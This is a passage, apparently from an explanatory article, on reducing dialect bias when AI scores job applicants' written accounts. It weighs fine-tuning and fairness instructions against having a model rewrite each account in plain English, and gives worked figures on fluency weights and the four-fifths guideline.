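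In the fine-tuning experiment with tweets, training a model to ignore dialect reduced some gaps and widened others. Instructions to be fair also had inconsistent effects. Neither method is dependable without new tests of the finished scorer.

Employers could instead have a model rewrite every account in the same plain English before scoring it. Walsh and Ivan similarly had a model rewrite all the answers at about a third-grade reading level. The standard deviation of the scores barely changed, from 1.17 to 1.13, so the scorer could still distinguish between the answers. But their scorer already gave little weight to reading level, so the experiment can't show how much rewriting would help with a scorer that favors polished prose.

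At best, normalizing would have the same effect as AI that evens out every applicant's wording without changing the content. In the earlier example, evening out the wording cut the weight on fluency from 0.7 to 0.1 and raised the correlation with performance from 0.50 to 0.69. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 0.35 to about 0.07 standard deviations. A cutoff that passed 20 percent of the more fluent group would then pass 18 percent of the other, well within the four-fifths guideline.

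Rewriting will probably lose some relevant details, which would lower the weight on performance as well. That weight could fall from 0.5 to 0.3 before the normalized score became as poor a measure as the original:

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.26) = 0.50

Normalizing the accounts could be worthwhile even if the rewriter is imperfect, provided that it removes most differences in fluency. It requires a second model call for each account and people to check a sample of the rewrites. They should check each dialect separately, because a rewriter that misunderstands the habitual "be" would remove evidence of good conduct mainly from the accounts of people who speak African American English. Applicants might reasonably object to being scored on words they did not write, and employers should keep the originals in case someone challenges a decision.
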